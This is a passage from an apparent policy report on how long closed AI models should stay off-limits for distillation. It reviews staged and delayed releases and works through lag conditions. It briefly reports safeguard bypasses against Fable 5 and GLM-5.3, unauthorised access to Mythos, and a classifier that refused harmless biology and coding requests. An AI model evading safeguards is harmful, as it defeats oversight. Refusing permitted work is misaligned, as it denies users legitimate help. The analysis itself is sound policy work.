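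Goodman and colleagues thought that a new computer took one or two years to spread beyond the government's reach. An open-weight student model is beyond its reach on the day the developer posts the weights. Officials who raised the supercomputer threshold too early could have lowered it again, which would have brought every machine not yet sold back under control. A published model can't be brought back under control, so too short a lag does permanent damage, while too long a lag delays the licensee by some months.

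The satellite delay depended on information going out of date, but only some of what a student model learns from its teacher does. An attack on a particular flaw in Firefox loses most of its value as users install the update, much as a picture of a tank column does when the tanks move. General skill at finding flaws stays useful longer because programmers keep writing new code. A method for growing a virus, like a picture of an airfield, will be as useful in three years as it is today.

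## What staged and delayed releases have shown

AI developers sometimes delay releasing their models, by choice or because a government has asked them to. In a staged release, a developer gives more people access over time or releases progressively stronger versions. These delays are more like a lag on training rights than export controls are, because they apply to the same products and last for weeks or months. They can show what people do with the extra time, but rarely what would have happened without it.

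### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of believable text. OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November.

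Four research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 early. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the models' news stories. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07 out of 10, the next version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the version before it, which was a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and found that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

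By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs on 22 August. Their model was as large as the full GPT-2 and took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train. For the last eleven weeks of the delay, anyone could download a substitute for the model OpenAI was withholding.

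When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also saw no wave of abuse during the eleven weeks when Gokaslan and Cohen's version was public, which supports the second explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because few criminals may have noticed the replica, and nobody can count machine-written spam that passes for human writing.

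### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had no plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that others would soon have similar models. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

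On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking the flaws, reporting them and writing fixes had become the slow part of the work. The number of flaws found is therefore weak evidence of how much safer the delay made anyone, and Mozilla's 423 fixes to Firefox in April are better evidence. Anthropic had also admitted only about 200 organisations, though it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools.

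The restriction also did not hold completely. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, points to reports that a group of Discord users got into Mythos when access was most limited. He thinks people exaggerate the security of closed models in general.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a permanent programme with three levels of access for verified security professionals. The restriction on Mythos 5 has no end date.

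The defenders' head start ended because a competitor caught up. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later. By Z.ai's own figures, it was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, nevertheless treat GLM-5.3 as the development the company had warned about. Z.ai is only one company, and Anthropic had predicted many, but a defender who had counted on six more months would have run out of time. A lag based on a forecast needs to allow for competitors catching up earlier than predicted.

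No one can say how many attacks the head start prevented, because no similar set of organisations went without it. The two groups of partners offer a rough comparison. If the April group had fewer unfixed flaws than the June group when GLM-5.3's weights came out, its eight extra weeks of access might be the reason. However, the April group included some of the world's richest software companies, which would probably have fixed their flaws faster anyway. A fairer test would give a random half of several hundred similar open-source projects access two months early, and later compare how many attacks each half suffered.

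### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

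The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and all the models it tested could write the one attack in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

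Anthropic spent the interval training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users then complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work.

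Under a rule that counts months from a model's release, the lag for Fable 5 would have started on 9 June and kept running during the 19 days when Anthropic could not sell it. Anthropic would have lost part of its protected income, and most defenders would have lost part of their time with the model. A policy could pause the lag while a model is off the market, but open-weight competitors would keep developing their models, so a long suspension would make the eventual right to train on the suspended model less valuable.

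Two weeks after the order, the government intervened before a release instead of after it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that from 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations at the government's request. The concern was again hacking. *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, a post by a software engineer, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The engineer objects that nobody had published the approval criteria, the length of the preview or the condition for ending it.

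During the preview, CAISI examined the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also used the time to learn how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. It released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official replied that companies needed no such permission. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing of new models and set up a voluntary scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that the scheme gives the government up to 30 days of early access.

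OpenAI called its own delay voluntary. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI had good reason to agree anyway, because the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market. Voluntary delays under that kind of pressure show that the government can obtain one quickly, but not that developers would accept a similar arrangement for training rights without that pressure.

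### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after testing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. Only selected partners had access at first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

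Z.ai got its most impressive test result before the hold. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, working with two universities and several Chinese security companies, had used the model to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. The company published that figure on the day it announced the model. The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026), an item in a news digest, adds that Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, which usually means that the software's maintainers know about a flaw but the public does not. Two weeks was far too short for maintainers to fix more than 2,000 flaws and for users to install the fixes, since organisations typically take over a month just to install them.

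It is harder to see what the two weeks achieved. The model card released with the weights of *GLM-5.3* lists benchmark scores but does not describe the safety testing. Fasano and colleagues tried simple techniques for getting round the model's safeguards, which succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's guarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is plausible because Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

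The licence does little to restrict misuse either. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, reports that Z.ai requires a security review only from businesses that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. People had downloaded the full model 94,403 times by 2 September. The analysis dates the upload to 25 August, while IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on the evening of 28 August. If both are right, the hold lasted eleven days, rather than the fourteen that the announcement date suggests. The three-day difference is about a fifth of the fourteen days, though it would hardly matter in a lag of half a year.

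The five delays differ in who benefited from them and in what brought them to an end.

| Model | Length of delay | Stated reason | Early access | Work in the interval | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 days | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Four research groups | Studies of misuse, a detector | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| Mythos Preview | 63 days until Fable 5 | Hacking | About 50 organisations, later 200 | Finding and fixing flaws | Safeguards for a public version |
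| Fable 5 | 19 days | A way round its safeguards | None, though some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 days | A new classifier | The government lifted its order |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Government concern about hacking | About 20 approved organisations | Government tests | OpenAI released it after talks |
| GLM-5.3 weights | 14 days | Hacking | Selected security partners | Safety tests | The date Z.ai had announced |

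Only Z.ai announced a date in advance and kept to it. That made its delay the easiest to plan around, but the date did not depend on whether anybody had fixed the flaws. Fable 5's return depended on a new safeguard, which gave Anthropic a reason to work fast but left customers unable to predict when they would get the model back. A lag on training rights could combine the two approaches by setting a date in advance and postponing it only if a test shows that a specified fix is still missing.

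The length of a delay partly determined what people could do during it. Government testers can examine a model in two weeks, and a developer can train a new classifier in less than three weeks. Repairing widely used software takes months, and of the four delays in 2026, only Mythos Preview's restriction lasted that long. Length alone was not enough, because nobody could have used GPT-2 to fix anything, however long OpenAI had waited.

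### How often releases are late, and why

These cases are famous partly because they were unusual. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

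GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. The usual problem was data-protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language. The 82% may be a little high, because companies rarely explain a delay fully and those that dislike a law have some reason to blame it.

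The study compares markets, so it cannot show how often developers hold a model back from everybody. A model that reached all countries nine months late would count as having no delay. The figures suggest that regulation explains most delays between places, but they do not measure how many months a safety concern adds before the first release.

One of its cases bears directly on when a lag should start. Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model available, reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days after American users. But European developers got access on the same day as American developers through Anthropic's API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Distillers need large numbers of automated requests, so the API date matters to them far more than the app date.

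### Two proposals with a delay built in

Some researchers want the law to require what GPT-2's first stage provided, a small public version of a large private model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that every developer of a frontier model publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The developer would train the analog on the same data, distil the frontier model into it, and publish the weights under a permissive licence. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the frontier model. Outside researchers could use it to study safety, because some methods that work on small models also work on larger ones. In one experiment, researchers switched off a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, and the same technique, after some translation, worked in models up to six times as large.

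The proposal amounts to a training right under which the developer makes the student model, or analog, and gives it away. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759 to make and host. They justify the delay of one to three months as long enough for developers to add safeguards to the full model and short enough for researchers to examine the analog while the full model is still new. They do not base those figures on any measurement of how long either task takes.

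With a lag that short, protecting both income and security would depend mostly on the size limit, which may be too loose. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its 32-billion-parameter student, at 4.8% of that size, would just qualify as an analog. That student came within three points of R1 in competition mathematics, though not in science. A company that needed only mathematics would have little reason to keep paying for R1. A student 0.5% of R1's size would be far weaker, but it might also be too simple to show the behaviour researchers most need to study.

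The second proposal would delay the frontier model itself. Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that foreign companies copy public models so fast that the American military loses its advantage before it has finished building on them. Elbaum would station Defense Department staff inside AI companies to spot major advances early. The National Security Council could then declare that a model offered a "strategic overmatch", and the military would negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public release. The government would pay the developer an "overmatch premium" for lost income.

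That premium could be large. Take again a model that earns $500 million a month at release and whose profit halves every four months, for a lifetime total of about $2.9 billion. If competitors keep improving while the military has the model to itself, a three-month exclusive period would cost the developer the first 41% of that total, or about $1.2 billion. Letting one private student appear six months early would cost it $56 million. Delaying a whole model costs far more than delaying the right to train on it, because a developer that delays the model turns away every customer.

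Elbaum accepts that foreign companies would begin distilling within days of the public release, but argues that developers release a new frontier model every four to six months, so the military would be using the next generation by the time a copy was ready. The delay would help the armed forces, but civilian defenders would get the model later than they do now. Licensees would also wait longer if their lag ran from the public release. With three months of exclusive military use, a six-month lag and three months to train a student, the first licensed student would appear a year after the military got the model.

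### Licences that open on a fixed date

Software companies have for years used licences whose restrictions expire after a fixed delay. MariaDB, a database company, created the Business Source Licence, which lets anyone read and change a program's code but restricts some commercial uses. Each version becomes open source on a date stated in the licence, at most four years after its release. In 2023 Sentry, which makes error-tracking tools, introduced the Functional Source Licence, which converts to open source after two years. Until then it forbids only competing uses, such as selling the program as a substitute for the company's own product. AI developers impose a similar restriction when they let customers use a model's outputs for almost anything except training a competitor.

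Anyone with a copy of the code already holds a licence that changes automatically on the stated date, and the company cannot cancel that change later if business is poor. Each version also has its own conversion date, so an update does not delay the opening of the old one. A training right could copy both features, but it would also have to require the developer to keep the old model running, because users of a closed model have no copy of it.

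Terms of two to four years suit programs that people keep using for a decade, but they would be too long to be useful for models. OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, so a two-year term would open it for training only this month, well over a year after open-weight models caught up with it. Substitutes can defeat a software licence too. Within weeks of HashiCorp moving its popular tool Terraform to the Business Source Licence in August 2023, other companies began developing the last open version as a free alternative, OpenTofu.

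AI developers have mostly avoided binding dates for delayed releases. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after it launched the model. In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would generally open each version once the next was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. A condition such as "stable" lets the developer decide when the wait ends. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 that August, six months after Musk's statement and a year after the model's release. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but that date was not binding either.

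Anthropic made a more limited promise in November 2025, to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would keep old teacher models from being lost, but it gives nobody else access to them. xAI did publish Grok 2, but the licence lets people fine-tune only Grok 2 itself and forbids them to use the model or its outputs to train any other general-purpose model.

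## Rules for setting the lag, with a worked example

Upadhyay et al. and Guan both chose their delays by judgement. A more careful choice would weigh four lengths of time: how long open-weight models take to catch up (T), how long a licensee takes to build a student (S), how long defenders need (D) and how long developers take to recover their costs (R). No published proposal combines them, so the derivation below is this reference's own. It uses only addition and subtraction.

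### The range of workable lags

Count everything in months from the closed model's release. A licensee may start training after L months and needs S more, so its student appears at L + S. The student adds something new only if no open-weight model has matched the teacher by then:

L + S < T.

If the licensee publishes the student's weights, attackers get them on the same day as everyone else. Defenders are ready in time only if

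L + S ≥ D.

Developers want to earn back their costs before anyone trains on the model, so they ask for

L ≥ R.

Subtracting S from both sides of the first two conditions, and combining all three, gives

max(D − S, R) ≤ L < T − S,

where "max" means the larger of the two values.

A lag that satisfies this exists only if D and R + S are both less than T. The student time does not affect the comparison of D with T, because defenders care about when the student appears. If defenders need longer than open-weight models take to catch up, no L can satisfy both defenders and licensees.

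The table works through four cases, in months. The values of S, D and R are assumptions, chosen to show how the range behaves.

| Case | T | S | D | R | L must be at least | L must be less than | Workable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast catch-up | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Slower cost recovery | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | none |
| Cyber | 6.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 1 | 10.5 | 5 | none |
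| Better defences against copying | 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 to 6.5 |

In the first case, T is close to the fastest catch-up in Epoch AI's data, where the median is about seven months. Suppose a developer releases its model on 1 January and the lag is two months. Licensees start training on 1 March, and the first student appears in mid-April. Defenders have been ready since 1 April. An open-weight model matches the teacher on 1 May, so the student leads every free model for about two weeks. Even the shortest workable lag would give the student a lead of only a month, so few companies would pay much for this licence.

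Raising R to three months leaves no workable lag. Licensees would have to start on 1 April and finish before 1 May, but they need six weeks.

That result depends on whether the developer counts S toward R. Licensed competition begins only when the student appears, so a developer could require just L + S ≥ R. With R at three months, the lag then needs to be only 1.5 months, and the original range applies again. Developers have reason to prefer the stricter condition because they don't control S, and a licensee might finish sooner than expected.

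R is also the most disputed of the four quantities. In reply to Dean Ball, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that he cannot consistently claim both that the frontier stays valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

The cyber case takes T from the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in October, and assumes that slow-moving defenders such as hospitals need a year to prepare. The student would have to stay unpublished until month 12 to give them that year, but open-weight models would end the preparation time at month 6.5 at the latest, whatever the licence's terms. With a two-month lag, the student would appear at month 3.5, leaving defenders three months less to prepare.

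In the last case, better defences against copying slow the unlicensed distillers and raise T from four months to eight. The range for the lag widens to 1.5–6.5 months, and a student trained after the shortest lag would lead for five months. Stricter enforcement therefore makes a training right more valuable. The four extra months are within the rough estimate that distillation saves three to five months, though nobody has yet shown that the defences work that well.

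All four cases assume a licensee that already has a strong base model. Thinking Machines developed Inkling from scratch in just under nine months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that started from scratch when the lag ended and took nine months would be too late in every row of the table, even if L were zero.

### Where the conditions can bend

The first condition assumes that the student learns everything its teacher can do. Suppose it gains only a share f of the teacher's lead over the best free model at release. If open-weight models improve steadily, they reach the student's level after f × T months, so L has to be less than f × T − S. In the first case, if the student gains 80% of the lead, L has to be between 1.5 and 1.7 months, and at 75% no lag works. If T is eight months, L can still be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 months when the student gains 75%. A licensee that adds good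 training of its own may end up with a more capable model than f alone would predict.

If the student is kept private, the condition on D no longer applies, apart from the risk that somebody steals the student's weights or distils it through the licensee's service. The range becomes 1 to 2.5 months in the first case and 1 to 5 months in the cyber case, which previously had no range.

A licence could set two dates, one for starting training and a later one for publishing the weights. In the cyber case, a licensee that started after one month would have a private student model at month 2.5. It could sell access to the model for four months and publish the weights at month 6.5, when open-weight models had the same skill. Publishing then would do little harm to defenders, and the licensee could earn money without waiting a year. The licensee would have to keep the weights well protected until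 publication.

The upper limit on L also assumes that buyers care only about ability. Sequoia Capital argues that the risk of a hidden backdoor makes Chinese open weights unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that independent testers found such models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. A defence contractor might therefore pay to train on a documented American teacher even after a free model matched its ability. But students don't reliably inherit their teachers' safety behaviour, so much of the benefit would come from the records, which would let the contractor prove where its training data came from. Nobody has measured how many months of ability a buyer would give up for that.

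Finally, nobody knows T when a new model comes out. The ten completed catch-up times in Epoch AI's September data show how much this matters. For each date the student might appear, the table gives the number of closed models that no open-weight model had yet matched.

| Months from the teacher's release to the student's (L + S) | Teachers still unmatched |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 |
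| 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 7 | 6 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 of 10 |

Licensees would have lost nothing by waiting until the seventh month instead of the sixth, but nearly everything by waiting until the eighth. The timing of that drop is partly luck, because all ten matches come from only five open-weight releases. Still, a policymaker who sets L just under the expected limit risks selling a right that turns out to be worthless.

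### Four ways to fix the date

A policy can turn these conditions into a date by setting the lag in months, or by tying it to the release of a set number of newer models, the progress of open-weight models, or defenders' completion of a specified task.

| Rule | Who decides | How companies could game it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Legislators or the contracting parties, in advance | Prolonging a preview, retiring the old model early | The number goes out of date |
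| Model generations | The developer, through its releases | Renaming or postponing models | The lag shrinks when progress speeds up |
| Index tied to the best open-weight model | A testing agency | Tuning models to the tests | Noisy scores, or no new open-weight models |
| Defence milestone | A security agency | Withholding evidence, fixing only easy flaws | Defenders never reach it, or reach it too late |

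Software companies have tried three of these rules. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) divides delayed open-source releases into those with a fixed delay, those triggered by an event such as the next version, and those that depend on a condition such as funding. Fixed delays have become the usual choice. Conditional promises are the least dependable because companies do not always keep them.

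One of the oldest examples suggests that a delay may not earn the seller much. The makers of Ghostscript, a program for processing print files, used to release each version under a free licence about a year late. They dropped the delay in 2006 after finding that it did little to make companies pay, because their customers were paying to avoid the free licence's obligations. A seller of training rights should find out whether licensees would pay for early access or mainly for reasoning traces and support.

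#### A fixed term

A fixed term is the easiest rule for licensees to plan around. It also leaves officials little to decide after the release, so companies have little to lobby about. Upadhyay and colleagues would make their fixed deadline voluntary in the first year and mandatory from the second, so that regulators could correct mistakes before the deadline became binding.

The weakness is that T changes. A five-month term is short enough in the table's last case, where T is eight months. If T then fell to four, the student would appear at month 6.5, two and a half months after a free model had matched its teacher. Goodman and colleagues advised the government to review its supercomputer threshold every year, but the government did not. A law could prevent missed reviews by making the number expire after a year, which would force officials to choose a new one.

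#### A number of generations

Suppose a licensee may train on a model once its developer has released two successors. The table applies that rule to past releases, using dates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Second successor | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 6.1 |
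| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 2.5 |

The same rule gives lags ranging from two and a half to almost eleven months. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 without changing the version number, and counting that update as a new generation would have cut the longest lag to 7.6 months.

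A generation rule also shortens the lag when progress speeds up, which is bad for security. Hospitals install updates no faster when developers release new models every few weeks. The rule's one real merit is commercial, because a developer usually earns less from a model after replacing it.

Under a lag counted in model generations, a developer's last models would never become available for training if it stopped releasing new ones. Schoen and colleagues describe how the volunteers behind KDE, a desktop environment, guarded against a similar danger. KDE depended on Qt, a company's software library, so a foundation obtained the right to release Qt under a free licence if the company substantially stopped developing it for more than a year. Later contracts required a free version within 12 months of any proprietary one. A lag counted in generations would need a similar deadline.

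#### An index tied to open-weight models

The index has to permit training on a closed model while open-weight models are still some distance behind it. The simplest index would wait until an open-weight model matched the closed one, but that sets L equal to T, so the student always appears S months too late.

If open-weight models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the same rate as the closed frontier, they will gain 3.5 points in the three months a licensee might need. Giving the student a further two months in the lead requires another 2.3 points. Training could therefore begin once the best open-weight model was within about 5.8 points of the teacher.

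The index works as intended for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 in Epoch AI's May data. The first open-weight model within 5.8 points was Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.22 and came out 2.3 months later. A student started then and finished in three months would have appeared 5.3 months after Gemini 3 Pro, well before Kimi K3 matched the teacher at 7.9 months.

The index would have failed with GPT-5, which scored 150.00. An open-weight Qwen model released two weeks earlier had scored 145.81, so the lag would have been zero. Open-weight models then took about eight months to match GPT-5, so even after a lag of almost five months, a licensee would still have been ahead of them. An index needs a minimum lag to protect developers and defenders from accidents like this.

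The choice of tests matters as much as the number of points. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a much wider gap on private tests than on public ones. A company that wanted to use newer models as teachers could gain that right months early by tuning its own open-weight model to the public tests. An agency with private tests, such as CAISI, could make this harder.

Comparing models by training compute instead of test scores would be simpler but worse. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the Biden administration's 2025 rule on model weights compared a closed model with the most advanced published one by the number of operations used in training. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS for a ruling. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations to train as the free model Kimi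 K2.5, which scored slightly higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the difference is too large for that to matter. A rule of this kind would have treated Grok 4 as the more advanced model.

Licensed students create a further problem if they count as open-weight models in the index. Suppose a licensee publishes a student that scores 149, and a developer then releases a closed model that scores 154. The student is already within 5.8 points, so the right to train on the new model begins the day that model is released. The next student raises the index again. To prevent this, the agency would have to exclude licensed students and any later models that learned from them.

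The index could also stall. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert predicted that the American government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their models. American companies would then most need a model they could lawfully train on, but none would ever become available under the index. A maximum lag would solve this because the wait would end even if the index had stalled.

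#### A defence milestone

A milestone ties the date directly to D. For example, an agency might require that maintainers have fixed 95% of the severe flaws the teacher found in a list of important programs, and that 80% of monitored computers run the fixed versions. If defenders met both targets in two months, licensees would not have to wait six.

Thinking Machines takes this approach to releasing models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It wants to widen access in stages, from a limited group of users to the public and eventually to open weights, moving to each stage only when the evidence supports it. It says it has not settled what evidence should be enough or how to measure whether defenders are ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also bases openness on demonstrated safety and the risks in each context. These proposals have the right aim, but licensees cannot plan training runs around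 a test that has not been defined.

American practice so far would make planning harder still. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the government's review of frontier models is voluntary, that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, and that it reportedly exempts American open-weight models. An agency that used milestones would need a mandatory review, a published framework, and no exemption for American open-weight models.

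Companies that prefer a long lag may hold much of the evidence of flaws, since they run the models that find them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning from David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies. A milestone that only those companies could certify would be an example of this.

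A milestone also cannot help once D exceeds T. In the cyber case, open-weight models would have the skill by month 6.5, but defenders would not reach the milestone until month 12. Between those dates, the milestone would hold back only licensees. It should therefore lapse when an independent agency finds that a freely available model has the same dangerous skill.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026 combines a schedule with a test. AI companies would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In exchange, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The same combination would suit a training right. A fixed term, renewed every year in light of an index, could set when training starts, and a milestone could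 determine when a licensee may publish a student with dangerous skills. Most licences would need only the fixed term.

### Starting the clock

The conditions measure every period from the same day, but different people get access on different days. The best starting date for a lag is the day any eligible company can buy API access to the model. Developers begin to earn substantial income around then, and unlicensed distillers can start collecting outputs. Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that federal review can take up to 30 days. If a two-month lag started when the developer submitted its model for that review, half of the lag could pass before the first sale.

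Early access for defenders should also shorten the lag. If they get the model h months before its general release, they need only D − h months after it, and the security condition becomes L + S ≥ D − h. In the first case, with two months of early access, defenders would need no lag. R would then set the minimum, and the range would widen from 1.5–2.5 months to 1–2.5 months. This gives developers a reason to run a staged release well, provided that defenders use the time.

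To stop developers from prolonging a paid preview, the policy could start the lag automatically after 90 days of preview, or once paying customers exceed a set number. The lag should run separately for each version, so that an update does not postpone the right to train on the previous version.

### Different skills and irreversible releases

A single lag would have to be long enough for the most dangerous skill. If programming needed two months, hacking twelve and biology several years, the single lag would be several years, which would be useless to a company that wanted to train a bookkeeping assistant. A better licence would allow training on ordinary outputs first and some security work later, and would exclude dangerous biology.

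The seller would have to sort its outputs, probably with a classifier that would make mistakes. Thinking Machines hopes that developers can remove specialised biological knowledge from training data without much harm to other abilities, and cites early experiments that support this. It also warns that a capable model may be able to recover the removed knowledge through general reasoning.

The finished student therefore needs its own test. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of it to comply with harmful requests, then compared their hacking and weapons-related abilities with those of existing open-weight models. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. A licence could require the same comparison, run by someone other than the licensee. The licensee could then release a student early if it was no more dangerous than existing open-weight models,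 even if its teacher was far more dangerous.

This test has to come before publication because nobody can undo a release, as even supporters of open weights concede in the July letter that Microsoft (2026) published. It is therefore safer to start with a late publication date while D is uncertain and move it earlier as evidence comes in. Uncertainty about T is a reason to let private training start early, since a late start could make the whole licence worthless. A policy can do both by setting separate dates for private training and publication.

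### Eligibility, metering and audit

Sequoia's essay leaves open how to choose the buyers. The criteria should at least cover who owns the company, how well it can protect stored outputs, and whether it accepts inspections. The seller should not apply them alone, because it could turn away its closest competitors and cite security as the reason.

Anyone can use a student with public weights, so eligibility determines who gets paid for making it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to act at the right chokepoints. In a licensing scheme, those points are the delivery of the outputs and the decision to publish the student.

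Strict verification might exclude universities and small companies, which could not afford the security staff. Hosted training would let them take part. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune a model while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can end access. A host could offer the same arrangement for training on a licensed teacher's outputs. The customer would choose the prompts and the training method, but the outputs would never leave the host's servers, so nobody could copy them onto a drive.

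The seller can easily meter the tokens it delivers to each licensee, but not the outputs a licensee gets elsewhere. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to prevent. For example, an application developer might have millions of conversations between its customers and a frontier model. A licensee could buy them before the lag ends, and the seller's meter would not count them. The licence should therefore cover all outputs of the model, wherever the licensee got them.

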